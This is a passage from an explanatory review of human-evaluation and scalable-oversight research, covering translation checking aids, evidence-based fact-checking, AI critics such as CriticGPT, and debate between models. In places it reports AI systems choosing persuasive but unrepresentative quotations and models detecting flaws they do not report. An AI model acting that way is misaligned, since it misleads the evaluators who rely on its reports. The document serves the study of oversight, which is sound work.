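Half of the translations in the experiment were unsafe, which is far more than most people would encounter. Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier study of hospital instructions, in which 2% of the sentences that Google Translate had put into Spanish risked significant harm to a patient. Suppose people judged 1,000 sentences like these with the same success as in the experiment:

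- Without an aid, they would approve about 10 of the 20 harmful sentences and send about 262 of the 980 good ones for an unnecessary review.
- With a question table, they would approve about 6 harmful sentences and send about 149 good ones for review.

The question table would be worth having because it would reduce both kinds of mistake. But more than nine out of ten sentences sent for review would still be fine, so a busy bilingual reviewer might start to skim them.

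The question table may also do worse outside the experiment. AskQE detects reversed meanings best and additions worst. Six of the ten unsafe translations reversed a meaning, for instance by adding or removing a "not", and only one added harmful content. A fairer test would include more errors like the invented address.

### Writing a message and judging one

An earlier experiment was much less encouraging about back-translation. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) asked 52 English speakers to write messages for websites in Czech or Estonian, which they didn't know. Each person saw a web form with a message in English, such as a special request to a hotel, and typed the message into a translation tool. They could reword their English until they were happy with the result. For each message, the tool offered a random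 combination of back-translations, suggested paraphrases and highlights on English words that might have caused errors. Native speakers later rated the translations.

Back-translation raised people's confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale but didn't significantly improve their translations. People who had only a back-translation rated their confidence at 4.15 on average, compared with 2.84 for those who had only highlights, yet the quality of their translations was almost the same, at 4.24 and 4.13. Across the whole experiment, the correlation between confidence and translation quality was only 0.14, so confident people were hardly more likely to have produced a good translation.

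People may have noticed errors without managing to fix them, because somebody who spots an error in a back-translation still has to find English words that the machine will translate better. One participant wrote "I teach my son English", and the Czech said that the participant was teaching their son an Englishman. Changing "English" to "English language" fixed it. Another participant replaced "has expired" with "out of date" in a question about an identity card, and the Czech got worse, because the new phrase came out as something like "got obsolete".

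Rewording can also change the message. In the minority of cases with a complete earlier attempt, the researchers compared it with the final version. When people had only a back-translation, the final translation matched their own English 0.33 points better, but their English had moved 0.24 points away from the message they were supposed to send. Some raters may have been too strict about harmless changes in wording, but most of the improvement was lost either way. The final translation was only 0.10 points closer to the intended message, which was not a significant improvement.

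The translations also had little room to improve, since they averaged 4.19 out of 5. In the Spanish experiment, however, half of the translations had been chosen because they were unsafe, and people could ask for a bilingual review instead of repairing them. A back-translation may therefore help someone decide whether to send a translation even if it doesn't help them write a better one.

### Physicians and hospital instructions

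Mehandru and colleagues studied a decision more like the one in the Spanish experiment, but with real errors by a translation system. They recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese and showed them 28 sentences from the instructions that emergency patients receive when they leave hospital. Google Translate had translated the sentences into Chinese. The physicians first decided without help whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. Then 35 of the physicians judged the same translations again with back-translations, and the other 30 did so with quality estimates.

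The quality estimates came from a model that gives each translation a score between −1 and 1. The researchers thought that physicians would find the scores hard to interpret, so they replaced them with three descriptions:

| Score | What the physician read, in short |
|---|---|
| Above 0.101 | The meaning is consistent with the original |
| 0.072 to 0.101 | Most of the meaning is there |
| Below 0.072 | Only some of the meaning is there, and significant parts are missing |

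The middle band is so narrow that a difference of 0.03, on a scale two points wide, could move a translation from the worst description to the best. The researchers chose the cut-offs using one bilingual physician's judgments of 125 sentences from simulated medical conversations.

The measure of the physicians' success was confidence-weighted accuracy. A right decision adds the physician's confidence divided by five, and a wrong decision subtracts the same amount. Being right with full confidence scores 1, and being wrong with a confidence of 2 out of 5 scores −0.4. The average score, multiplied by 100, rose significantly with quality estimates, from 11.2 to 19.6. It barely changed with back-translations, from 7.9 to 8.6.

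Back-translations were nevertheless much better than quality estimates at exposing dangerous errors. Three bilingual physicians had judged how much harm each translation might do, and they considered the risk high for the sentence "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee". Among physicians who saw a back-translation, 91% correctly refused to give the patient that translation, compared with 37% of those who saw a quality estimate. For a sentence about taking two antibiotics, the figures were 94% and 53%.

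The descriptions help explain this. Both translations fell into the middle band, so the physicians read in the description that most of the meaning was there. That may well have been true, but a physician couldn't tell from it whether the missing part was a polite phrase or what the surgeons did to the knee. A back-translation at least gives the physician something specific to judge. Of the nine translations that carried a moderate risk or worse, the model described two as consistent with the original.

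Back-translation didn't expose every inadequate translation. One sentence told patients to avoid aspirin and certain other painkillers, and the bilingual physicians judged its translation inadequate, with a mild risk. Only 31% of physicians with a back-translation rejected the translation, perhaps because the back-translation read normally. Of those with a quality estimate, 23% rejected it.

Back-translations helped a lot with dangerous errors but didn't improve the overall score, because physicians who saw them did better on bad translations, while those who saw quality estimates did better on good ones. Back-translations may have made physicians warier of every translation, since even a good Chinese sentence can come back as clumsy English. This caution could be reasonable in a hospital, where an unnecessary call to an interpreter usually does less harm than a wrong instruction about medicine.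 But confidence-weighted accuracy counts accepting a translation that endangers the patient the same as needlessly withholding a good one.

In the Spanish experiment, back-translation helped people judge both good and bad translations. The materials may explain the difference. Human translators originally produced the safe Spanish translations, and half of these had no planted error, so they probably came back as smooth English. The Chinese translations all came from a machine, and the researchers deliberately included complicated sentences and words with several meanings. An English reader would have found it harder to tell whether an error came from the translation or the back-translation. The physicians' results are probably a better guide to what happens when someone uses one system to translate difficult text in both directions.

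Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two aids. A hospital could use quality estimates to sort the translations and show physicians back-translations to catch the dangerous ones, but the experiment didn't test this. The physicians would also have to decide what to do when a translation has a good quality estimate but its back-translation looks wrong. Judging by the knee and antibiotics examples, they should believe the back-translation or ask someone who reads Chinese.

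### When the evaluator knows both languages

Highlights are more useful to someone who can read the translation. One participant in the Spanish experiment said they would help only people who already knew Spanish. A bilingual evaluator who sees a mark on *y la dirección* can see that the English mentions no address and confirm the error in a few seconds.

However, bilingual evaluators who check only the marked words may miss errors they would have found in an unmarked text. The highlighting models can miss many errors. In the Czech and Estonian experiment, their F1 scores for identifying bad words were between 0.14 and 0.37, where 1 would mean finding every bad word without a false alarm. Those models are old and were deliberately simple, so newer ones may do better. To find out whether highlights help bilingual evaluators, researchers would need to measure both the time saved and the number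 of errors evaluators find outside the marks.

Bilingual evaluators also disagree with one another. Ki and colleagues' five annotators agreed only moderately about 40 Spanish translations, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.449 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). The researchers kept the 20 translations with high agreement. Among these, all five annotators agreed about the safe ones, but on average one of the five disagreed about the unsafe ones. The raters of the Czech and Estonian messages agreed to a similar degree, and the three bilingual physicians had to meet to settle their differences about clinical risk.

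So some of the English speakers who were marked wrong for approving a translation labeled unsafe had agreed with a bilingual annotator. The researchers kept only the clearer cases, which made the gold labels more trustworthy but left out the translations people would most need help judging. If a language had no bilingual speakers, no one could supply such labels.

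## Does showing evidence help people check facts?

Unlike the English speakers in the translation experiments, people who check a fact in their own language can read the evidence for themselves. However, they usually lack the time or skill to find it. An AI can do the searching, but developers still have to decide how much of its work to show.

### Models that supply their sources

OpenAI's WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) was an early model of this kind. It was a version of GPT-3 trained to search, follow links, scroll and quote from pages in a text-only web browser. The browser saved each quotation with the page's title and domain name, and the model then wrote an answer based on the quotations. Evaluators compared pairs of answers, as in ordinary RLHF, but they could also see the quotations.

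The quotations were mainly meant to help the evaluators. Without them, an evaluator had to research the subject independently to judge whether an answer was true, and two evaluators might do this differently. The quotations let evaluators judge how well the sources supported each claim instead. Nakano and colleagues argue that this is easier to judge, and that researchers can write clearer instructions for it, so evaluators agree more often.

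DeepMind's GopherCite made the quotations shorter and stricter. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, had the model send each question to Google Search, read the results, and write an answer followed by a quotation. While the model was writing the quotation, the software let it produce only exact text from the source, so it could not invent one. Evaluators then judged two things:

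- An answer was "plausible" if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question.
- It was "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince the evaluator that the whole answer was true. If evaluators needed any other information, or happened to know that the answer was false, they had to mark it as unsupported.

GopherCite's best answers met both conditions on 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that needed a longer explanation. The evaluators seem to have read the quotations. When the researchers gave them correct answers to the factual questions, evaluators accepted 83.5% of those paired with the paragraph that contained the answer, but only 3.5% of those paired with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article.

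GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" if the reward model gave its best answer a low score. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers to the factual questions and more than 80% of its longer explanations met both conditions. Google DeepMind later used a similar idea in fact-checking, but gave the doubtful cases to people.

### How a genuine quotation can mislead

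GopherCite couldn't invent a quotation, but it could quote something false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its answers were often supported by the quotations but rarely true. For example, a document about a fictional world may support a claim that is false in the real one. WebGPT sometimes made the same mistake. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it answered that people can make a wish come true by the power of thought, and quoted an unreliable website.

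A quotation from a reliable source can mislead too. Suppose a medical review reports that a drug halved the number of headaches in its first trial, and adds in the next sentence that two larger trials found no effect. If an AI quotes only the first sentence, the quotation is accurate, but an evaluator who sees nothing else has no reason to doubt that the drug works. The evaluator can open the review and read on, but that takes the time the quotation was supposed to save.

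Training can make such omissions more common. GopherCite's reward model was given the quotation but not the rest of the document, because the researchers wanted it to judge from the same information as a user. It therefore could not penalise the AI for leaving out the next sentence. Nakano and colleagues warn that their method for training WebGPT rewards the model for picking references that evaluators will find convincing, even if these don't fairly represent the evidence. They expect this to get worse as models become more capable and questions more subjective. WebGPT makes fewer false statements than GPT-3, but they point out that citations make its answers look more authoritative, so people might trust it too much.

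### Ten passages or one explanation?

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people judge facts better with evidence than with an AI's explanation, which neither of the other projects did. In the study, 80 crowd workers each judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

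The researchers divided the workers into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. Another saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had chosen for each claim, about 1,900 words in all. A third saw a verdict and short explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same ten paragraphs. A fourth saw two opposing explanations, and the fifth saw both the ten paragraphs and the single explanation.

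People who saw only the claims judged 59% of them correctly, compared with 73% for those who read the passages and 74% for those who read the explanation. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, while reading the passages took about two and a half. But the explanation no longer looks like the better aid when the claims are divided by whether its verdict was right.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
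|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two opposing explanations | 73% | 56% |
| Ten passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

In the column headings, "the explanation" always means the single explanation, even for groups that didn't see it. When that explanation was wrong, the people who read it did worse than they would have by guessing at random. ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims, so these people would have scored slightly higher overall by copying every verdict.

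Many participants said they found the explanation convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others knew nothing about the subject and trusted ChatGPT. Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. When they rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. In one explanation, ChatGPT called a claim about the burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave details that showed it was true.

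The passages had problems too. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people who read passages scored only five points higher than people who had no help. These claims may have been harder, and the search program had found all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the 200 claims in the test. Missing evidence is hard to notice. One person accepted the false claim that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times, even though they found only a couple of tours in the passages. People who read passages were also more confident than people who read explanations alone, whether they were right or wrong.

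People who saw two opposing explanations had no single verdict to copy. This helped when the single explanation would have been wrong, but hurt when it would have been right. Most often, people chose whichever side sounded stronger. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT repeated that he was third when arguing for the claim, and said he was fifth when arguing against it. Someone who saw only these arguments could not check his ranking, but a passage that gave it would have settled the question.

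Sometimes ChatGPT failed to argue for the side it was given, so both explanations supported the same answer. People cited this agreement in about 27% of the reasons they gave. It was a useful clue, but a model better at defending false claims would not provide it.

Si and colleagues conclude that adding an explanation to the passages brought no benefit over passages alone. That is a little too strong. If the figures in the table are weighted by how often ChatGPT was right, people with both aids scored roughly 77%, compared with 73% or 74% for people with only passages, and an experiment with groups of 16 people can't rule out a gain of that size. But evaluators need to catch the AI's mistakes, and on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, people with both aids scored 43%, compared with 54% for people with only passages.

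### Google DeepMind's fact-checking assistant

Jain and colleagues ran a much larger test at Google DeepMind and published it in October 2025. Before the results were available, one of the researchers explained in a talk, *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024), why they chose fact-checking. It is a real safety problem, people find it hard enough that there is room for improvement, and its right answers are arguably more objective than people's preferences.

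The test used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Bard, now called Gemini, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and the majority rating became the gold label. The evaluators came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The researchers selected them for general competence but not for skill in checking facts. They could search the web even without the assistant.

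The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from human demonstrations to work in five steps. The paper illustrates them with a sentence about strawberries being a good source of vitamin C:

1. The assistant splits the sentence into separate claims. Here, one claim is that strawberries contain vitamin C, and another is that the amount is a significant share of what a person needs each day.
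2. It searches the web, usually getting about five results for each search, until it has enough information to judge every claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations, such as one giving the daily requirement for adults as 40 mg and another giving the vitamin C in 100 grams of strawberries as 58.8 mg. A program checks that every quotation appears word for word in the search results.
4. It explains what the quotations imply for each claim and gives a verdict on each.
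5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded any output that didn't follow the required format, which left about 33 on average. The assistant's answer was the most common verdict among the remaining outputs, and its confidence was the proportion that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs rated a sentence accurate, the answer was "accurate" with a confidence of 20/33, or about 61%. Confidence could never fall below 50% because there were only two possible verdicts.

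This method measures confidence by how consistently the assistant reaches the same verdict, so an assistant that makes the same mistake every time will get the highest confidence score for a wrong verdict. In this test, though, confidence predicted accuracy fairly well.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

The assistant alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Evaluators working without it were right on 75.1% on average, and their majority verdicts were right on 80.6%. But people did better than the assistant on the sentences it was least confident about.

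Jain and colleagues therefore kept the assistant's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used people's verdicts otherwise. In the example with 33 outputs, a sentence would go to people if 20 outputs agreed, but the assistant's verdict would stand if 21 did. This rule sent 280 sentences to people and left 1,638 with the assistant.

Setting aside the 280 doubtful sentences raises the assistant's accuracy from 87.7% to about 92%. It was right on about 1,682 of all 1,918 sentences, but on only about 169 (60.5%) of the doubtful ones. That leaves about 1,513 correct verdicts among the 1,638 sentences it kept.

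| Who judges the 280 doubtful sentences | Accuracy on those sentences | Correct out of all 1,918 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 60.5% | about 1,682 | 87.7% |
| Unassisted people, by majority | 71.3% | about 1,713 | 89.3% |
| People shown evidence, by majority | 84.5% | about 1,750 | 91.2% |
| People who make no mistakes | 100% | about 1,793 | 93.5% |

Jain and colleagues report 91.3% for people shown evidence, and the small difference comes from rounding. The last row is hypothetical and shows the limit of this approach. About 125 of the assistant's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences it kept. Evaluators couldn't have corrected those however well they worked, because their verdicts on those sentences didn't count.

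The 89.3% figure may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best on these sentences, instead of choosing it on one set and testing it on another. But a range of cut-offs below 74% beat the assistant alone, so sending doubtful cases to people can help even if the cut-off isn't exactly 62%.

### What should people see?

The researchers ran ten experiments at about the same time, one without the assistant and nine with different displays. Each person took part in only one. The table gives results for five of the ten on the 280 doubtful sentences, using individual verdicts rather than majority verdicts.

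| What people saw | Overall accuracy | When the assistant's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two full reports with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

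One chart caption in the paper gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but the text gives 67.3%, which also fits the separate results for right and wrong verdicts. The 45% was calculated from the other two figures in its row.

Evidence-only assistance (the third row) was the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy. People gained eight points when the assistant's verdict, which they didn't see, was right. When it was wrong, they did slightly better than unassisted people, though this difference could easily be chance. The quotations may still have been useful in those cases, because an assistant can find the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

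Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped people more than quotations alone when the assistant was right, but lowered their accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong, which was significant over-reliance. People also over-relied significantly when this display included a confidence score, and when they saw only a verdict and a confidence score. Accuracy did not fall significantly when people saw only a verdict or saw reasoning without verdicts, although the fall was close to significant for at least one of these displays.

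The low confidence scores should have made people doubt the verdicts. Every verdict in this set had a confidence of 62% or less, and the researchers told people they could treat the score as the chance that the verdict was right. People also saw several warnings that the information could be misleading. In another experiment, the researchers offered double pay for getting at least 80% right, but people who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than people without its help when the assistant was wrong.

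Search results alone had little effect in the DeepMind study, but Si and colleagues found that showing people ten passages raised accuracy by 14 points. Much of this difference is probably due to the comparison groups. Participants in Si and colleagues' study mostly guessed when they had no aid, while those in the DeepMind study could search the web themselves and gained little from seeing someone else's search results.

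The improvement seems to have come from the assistant's choice of quotations, not just from the extra time people spent. People took longer on each sentence with every kind of display, and evidence was among the slower ones, but those who saw only search results took the longest and hardly improved.

The two opposing reports were a simple form of debate, with one turn for each side. This format removed the over-reliance that a single report had caused, but it also removed the benefit. Accuracy was lower than with any other display, though not significantly lower than with no assistance. The researchers suggest that people may have ignored the reports, which together were twice as long as the next longest display. They also hadn't trained the assistant to argue for both sides, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a more carefully designed debate would work.

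### Was it the evidence or the practice?

The 73.3% in the last table is the accuracy of individuals, and each sentence had too few ratings for majority voting to help. To get the 84.5% that produced the overall result of 91.3%, Jain and colleagues reran the evidence display and collected more ratings, this time letting everyone from the earlier experiments take part. They then compared the result with the 89.3% from unassisted people in the first experiment, who hadn't had the same practice.

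A third wave of experiments casts doubt on this comparison. The researchers again opened it to everyone, and this time included a new unassisted group. On the 280 doubtful sentences, unassisted individuals scored 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second wave. That 6.8-point increase was larger than the improvement from showing evidence in the second wave.

| Experiment | No assistance | Evidence | Difference |
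|---|---|---|---|
| Second wave | 67.3% | 73.3% | 6.0 points |
| Second wave, with a bonus for accuracy | 68.9% | 72.4% | 3.5 points |
| Third wave | 74.1% | About 75.5% | About 1.4 points |

Only the six-point difference was statistically significant. The paper doesn't directly report individual accuracy with evidence in the third wave, so the last row uses the overall results, which were 89.9% with evidence and 89.7% without.

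Practice can't easily explain the six-point difference, because both groups worked at about the same time and the researchers spread people from the first experiment evenly between them. But the evidence for the difference is still fairly weak. Its p-value was 0.023, which would be reasonable support for a single comparison, but the researchers compared nine displays with the same unassisted group, which made it more likely that one would look helpful by chance. Under the Bonferroni correction, a strict way of allowing for this, a result would need a p-value below about 0.006 to be statistically significant.

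Practice could explain much more of the improvement in overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. When unassisted people from the third wave judged the doubtful sentences by majority vote, overall accuracy was 90.3%, so about half of the two-point improvement appeared without any evidence. Showing evidence in the third wave raised overall accuracy only to 90.5%, a difference of about four sentences out of 1,918.

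The two results with evidence, 90.5% and 91.3%, still differ by 0.8 points. Majority voting may account for some of this difference, and the rest could be chance. The earlier experiment averaged 6.4 ratings per sentence and the third wave only 3.6, and a larger group of evaluators is more likely to outvote one person's mistake.

People who come back for a third round of fact-checking may have been better at it from the start, which would raise the average score even if nobody had improved with practice. Some had also used the assistant in earlier rounds and might have learned better ways to search from it. If so, part of the benefit of the evidence would show up in the unassisted scores, and the third round would understate how useful the evidence was. Researchers could separate these explanations by following the same people over time and randomly assigning who gets the evidence in each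 round.

The third wave is the better guide for a developer who employs experienced evaluators. Evidence made little difference to the evaluators in that wave, but showing them quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores together lowered their individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, a statistically significant fall. Overall majority-vote accuracy was 88.9% with all of this shown, compared with 90.3% with no assistance.

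## Do AI critiques and opposing arguments help people find errors?

Evaluators who see quotations from a source still have to find an output's flaws themselves. A critique points out a possible flaw, and evaluators then decide whether the flaw is real.

### Training a model to criticise summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic model to review short summaries that answered questions about a text. One text was a story about a quiet king who does every job himself. The question was about the story's setting, and the answer given was a medieval kingdom. But the story's last words identify the king as Steve from the video game Minecraft, and the critique was that the answer should have mentioned the game.

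Evaluators first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then wrote critiques of the model's summaries, and later judged whether the model's own critiques were helpful. After each round, the researchers trained a new model on all the examples collected so far. A single model therefore learned to write summaries, detect and describe flaws in them, and predict whether people would find a description useful.

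In the main experiment, the model wrote eight critiques of each summary. Evaluators saw them with duplicates removed and the most promising first. They could adopt a critique with one click, edit it, or write their own. With this help they found about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the summaries written by the model, up from 54% without help, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

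Most of the extra flaws were minor, and evaluators edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, so they may have accepted whatever the model offered. To test this, the researchers asked some people to write misleading summaries with a hard-to-spot flaw. Other evaluators found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. (The paper's introduction gives the increase as 50%, but the increase from 27% to 45% is about two thirds.) The people who planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted evaluators' critiques valid, compared with 73% for unassisted evaluators.

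So the critic helped people find real flaws without making them much more gullible, but even with its help they missed more than half of the planted flaws. The task was also fairly easy, since people could do it themselves in at most about ten minutes. Saunders and colleagues caution that the benefit might not carry over to harder tasks.

### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

A model might detect that something is wrong with the medieval kingdom answer but be unable to explain that the setting is a game. To estimate how often this happens, Saunders and colleagues compared three ways of getting an answer from the same model.

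| Ability | How the researchers got the answer |
|---|---|
| Producing | Take one answer from the model |
| Detecting | Take two answers and keep the one the model rates as less likely to be flawed |
| Explaining | Take two answers, have the model criticise both, and keep the one in which a person confirms the less serious flaw |

The gaps are the differences in quality between these answers. For example, if a single answer scored 5.0 out of 7 on average, detection raised this to 5.6, and critiques raised it to 5.3, then critiques would have produced half the improvement that detection did.

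For summaries, models were better at detecting flaws than at explaining them, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. Larger models wrote better critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to fault, but they also detected flaws better. The researchers conclude that even large models may be able to detect problems that they don't report.

A less worrying explanation for part of the gap is that the model might recognise the writing style of someone who tends to write poor summaries, and mark the summary down without having found a flaw in it. The gap was also reversed on two artificial tasks, adding six-digit numbers and answering reading questions, where using critiques to choose answers worked better than using detection. This may be because a checker discards wrong critiques without penalty in this test, so the model can guess.

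### CriticGPT

Saunders and colleagues' critic learned by imitation, so it was unlikely to write a critique that no person would have written. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF and had it review computer code. This raised a difficulty, because evaluators who can't find a bug may also be unable to tell which critique of the code is best. The researchers got around it by having evaluators plant the bugs:

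1. An evaluator adds a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT has written, and describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The evaluator checks that an existing critic misses the bug at least once in three attempts.
3. The same evaluator compares several critiques of the altered code, and rates whether each one caught the planted bug and whether it invented others.
4. The researchers use the ratings as the human feedback for RLHF.

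When the researchers left out the planted bugs, evaluators agreed less about which critiques were good, and the resulting critic was much worse. By a rough extrapolation, a critic without any of this training would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to miss as few planted bugs.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review the same code. These reviewers reported a median of five years' Python programming experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. They made fewer comments than CriticGPT and sometimes didn't know the software library involved. McAleese and colleagues are sure that some people could outperform CriticGPT, but these reviewers came from the group that produced ChatGPT's training data.

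Evaluators also preferred the models' critiques of planted bugs to human critiques more than 80% of the time. The figure for naturally occurring bugs is less clear. The paper's abstract reports that evaluators preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time.

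**Invented bugs.** A critic that lists more problems will catch more real bugs, but it will also report more bugs that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance. Their software searched through 28 candidate critiques of each piece of code and chose the one with the highest total of

reward-model score + bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which reported more real bugs but also more false ones. The researchers don't know which bonus size would be best for training an AI, because finding out would mean repeating the whole training process for each size.

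Reviewers helped mainly by removing CriticGPT's false reports. When they received its critique as a draft, they often deleted comments but seldom added any. The edited critiques covered more of the serious problems than critiques reviewers wrote alone, and about as many as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those reviewers wrote alone. Together, reviewers and CriticGPT balanced catching serious problems against avoiding false or trivial complaints better than CriticGPT could at any setting. But because reviewers seldom added comments, they would probably not catch a bug that CriticGPT missed.

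McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that one evaluator had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second evaluator reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second evaluators rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the critiques' benefit, because the 24% covers only answers where the critic reported a problem. These answers also had no gold labels, so some evaluators may have agreed with a critique that was wrong.

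### AI code review in everyday use

CriticGPT reviewed short, separate pieces of code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer that can search a whole code base and run the code. It reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's own software, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company.

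The researchers chose to miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because they expected engineers to ignore a reviewer that wasted their time. They express the value of a comment as

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that fixing a bug now saves an hour later, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. If *p* is the chance that the comment is right, its expected value in minutes is 60*p* − 5 − 10(1 − *p*), so it is worth making if *p* is above about 21%. A comment about a spelling mistake that saves two minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly right, because checking it takes five.

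During training, OpenAI makes the opposite choice and tolerates false alarms to catch more mistakes, since no engineer has to read each report. The reviewer that engineers use leaves out more suspected bugs, so a clean review is weaker evidence that the code is correct. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk and warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that many comments were useful, but it doesn't show that 52.7% were correct, because an author can act on a wrong comment or ignore a right one. The reviewer uses the same underlying model as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it might overlook its own kind of mistake. When Codex had written the whole change, 46% of comments led to a revision, compared with 53% when a person had written it, and the researchers regard these rates as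 similar. But when they gave the reviewer less time to think, its detection of known bugs fell faster in Codex's code than in people's.

### Debate and the hidden story

When a lone critic invents a bug, nobody answers it. In a debate, the opposing AI can.

Many experiments have used multiple-choice questions about long stories, from the same collection that Bowman and colleagues used. The debaters have read the story, but the evaluator sees only their arguments and quotations. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) as evidence that debate can beat consultancy when the story is hidden from the evaluator. It adds that the advantage shrinks when the evaluator can read the story too, citing Khan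 and colleagues again and two 2022 papers by Parrish and colleagues.

It makes sense that the result depends on who can read the story. If one debater quotes only the favourable sentence from the review of the headache drug, the other can quote the second sentence, about the trials that found no effect. That may settle the question for an evaluator who can't see the review. An evaluator with the review open could have read the second sentence anyway, so the debate saves some searching but adds no new information. This may partly explain why two opposing reports did not help the fact-checkers in Google DeepMind's experiment, who could search the web themselves.

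Consultancy can also be an unfairly weak comparison. Researchers often make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so an evaluator who always believes it scores 50%, whereas in a debate one side always defends the right answer. A model that chooses its own answer may well be right more than half the time, and an evaluator who always believed it would then score above 50%.

Kenton and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs* (2024), argue that tests of debate should not rely only on hiding information from the judge. An AI that surpasses people will probably also reason better, be more creative and know more facts, and reading a document to the evaluator would not close those gaps. They therefore had weaker models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, code and logic. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's advantage over consultancy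 was smaller on these tasks, and weak or absent when the judge could see everything the debaters could.

### When the judge can see everything

Elasky and colleagues then studied when debate helps a judge that can see all the information. Their judges were also models, so the results are only indirect evidence about human judges. In each debate, a strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. A copy of the same model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with the solution and gives reasons. The two exchange further arguments, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The study compared debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

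The problems were 976 programming exercises and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A program can check both kinds of answer, so the researchers could reliably tell which answers were correct. Some of the judges were far weaker than the models they judged. For example, Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%.

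The researchers score the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 on correct solutions and its F1 on incorrect ones. If 60.8% of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts every solution is 60.8% accurate but catches no errors. Its F1 is about 0.76 on correct solutions and 0 on incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.38.

A rewritten version of the researchers' post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) adds mathematics problems and gives these scores:

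| Debater / judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Debate without replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 0.896 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.846 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.752 |
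| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Maths | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 0.709 |
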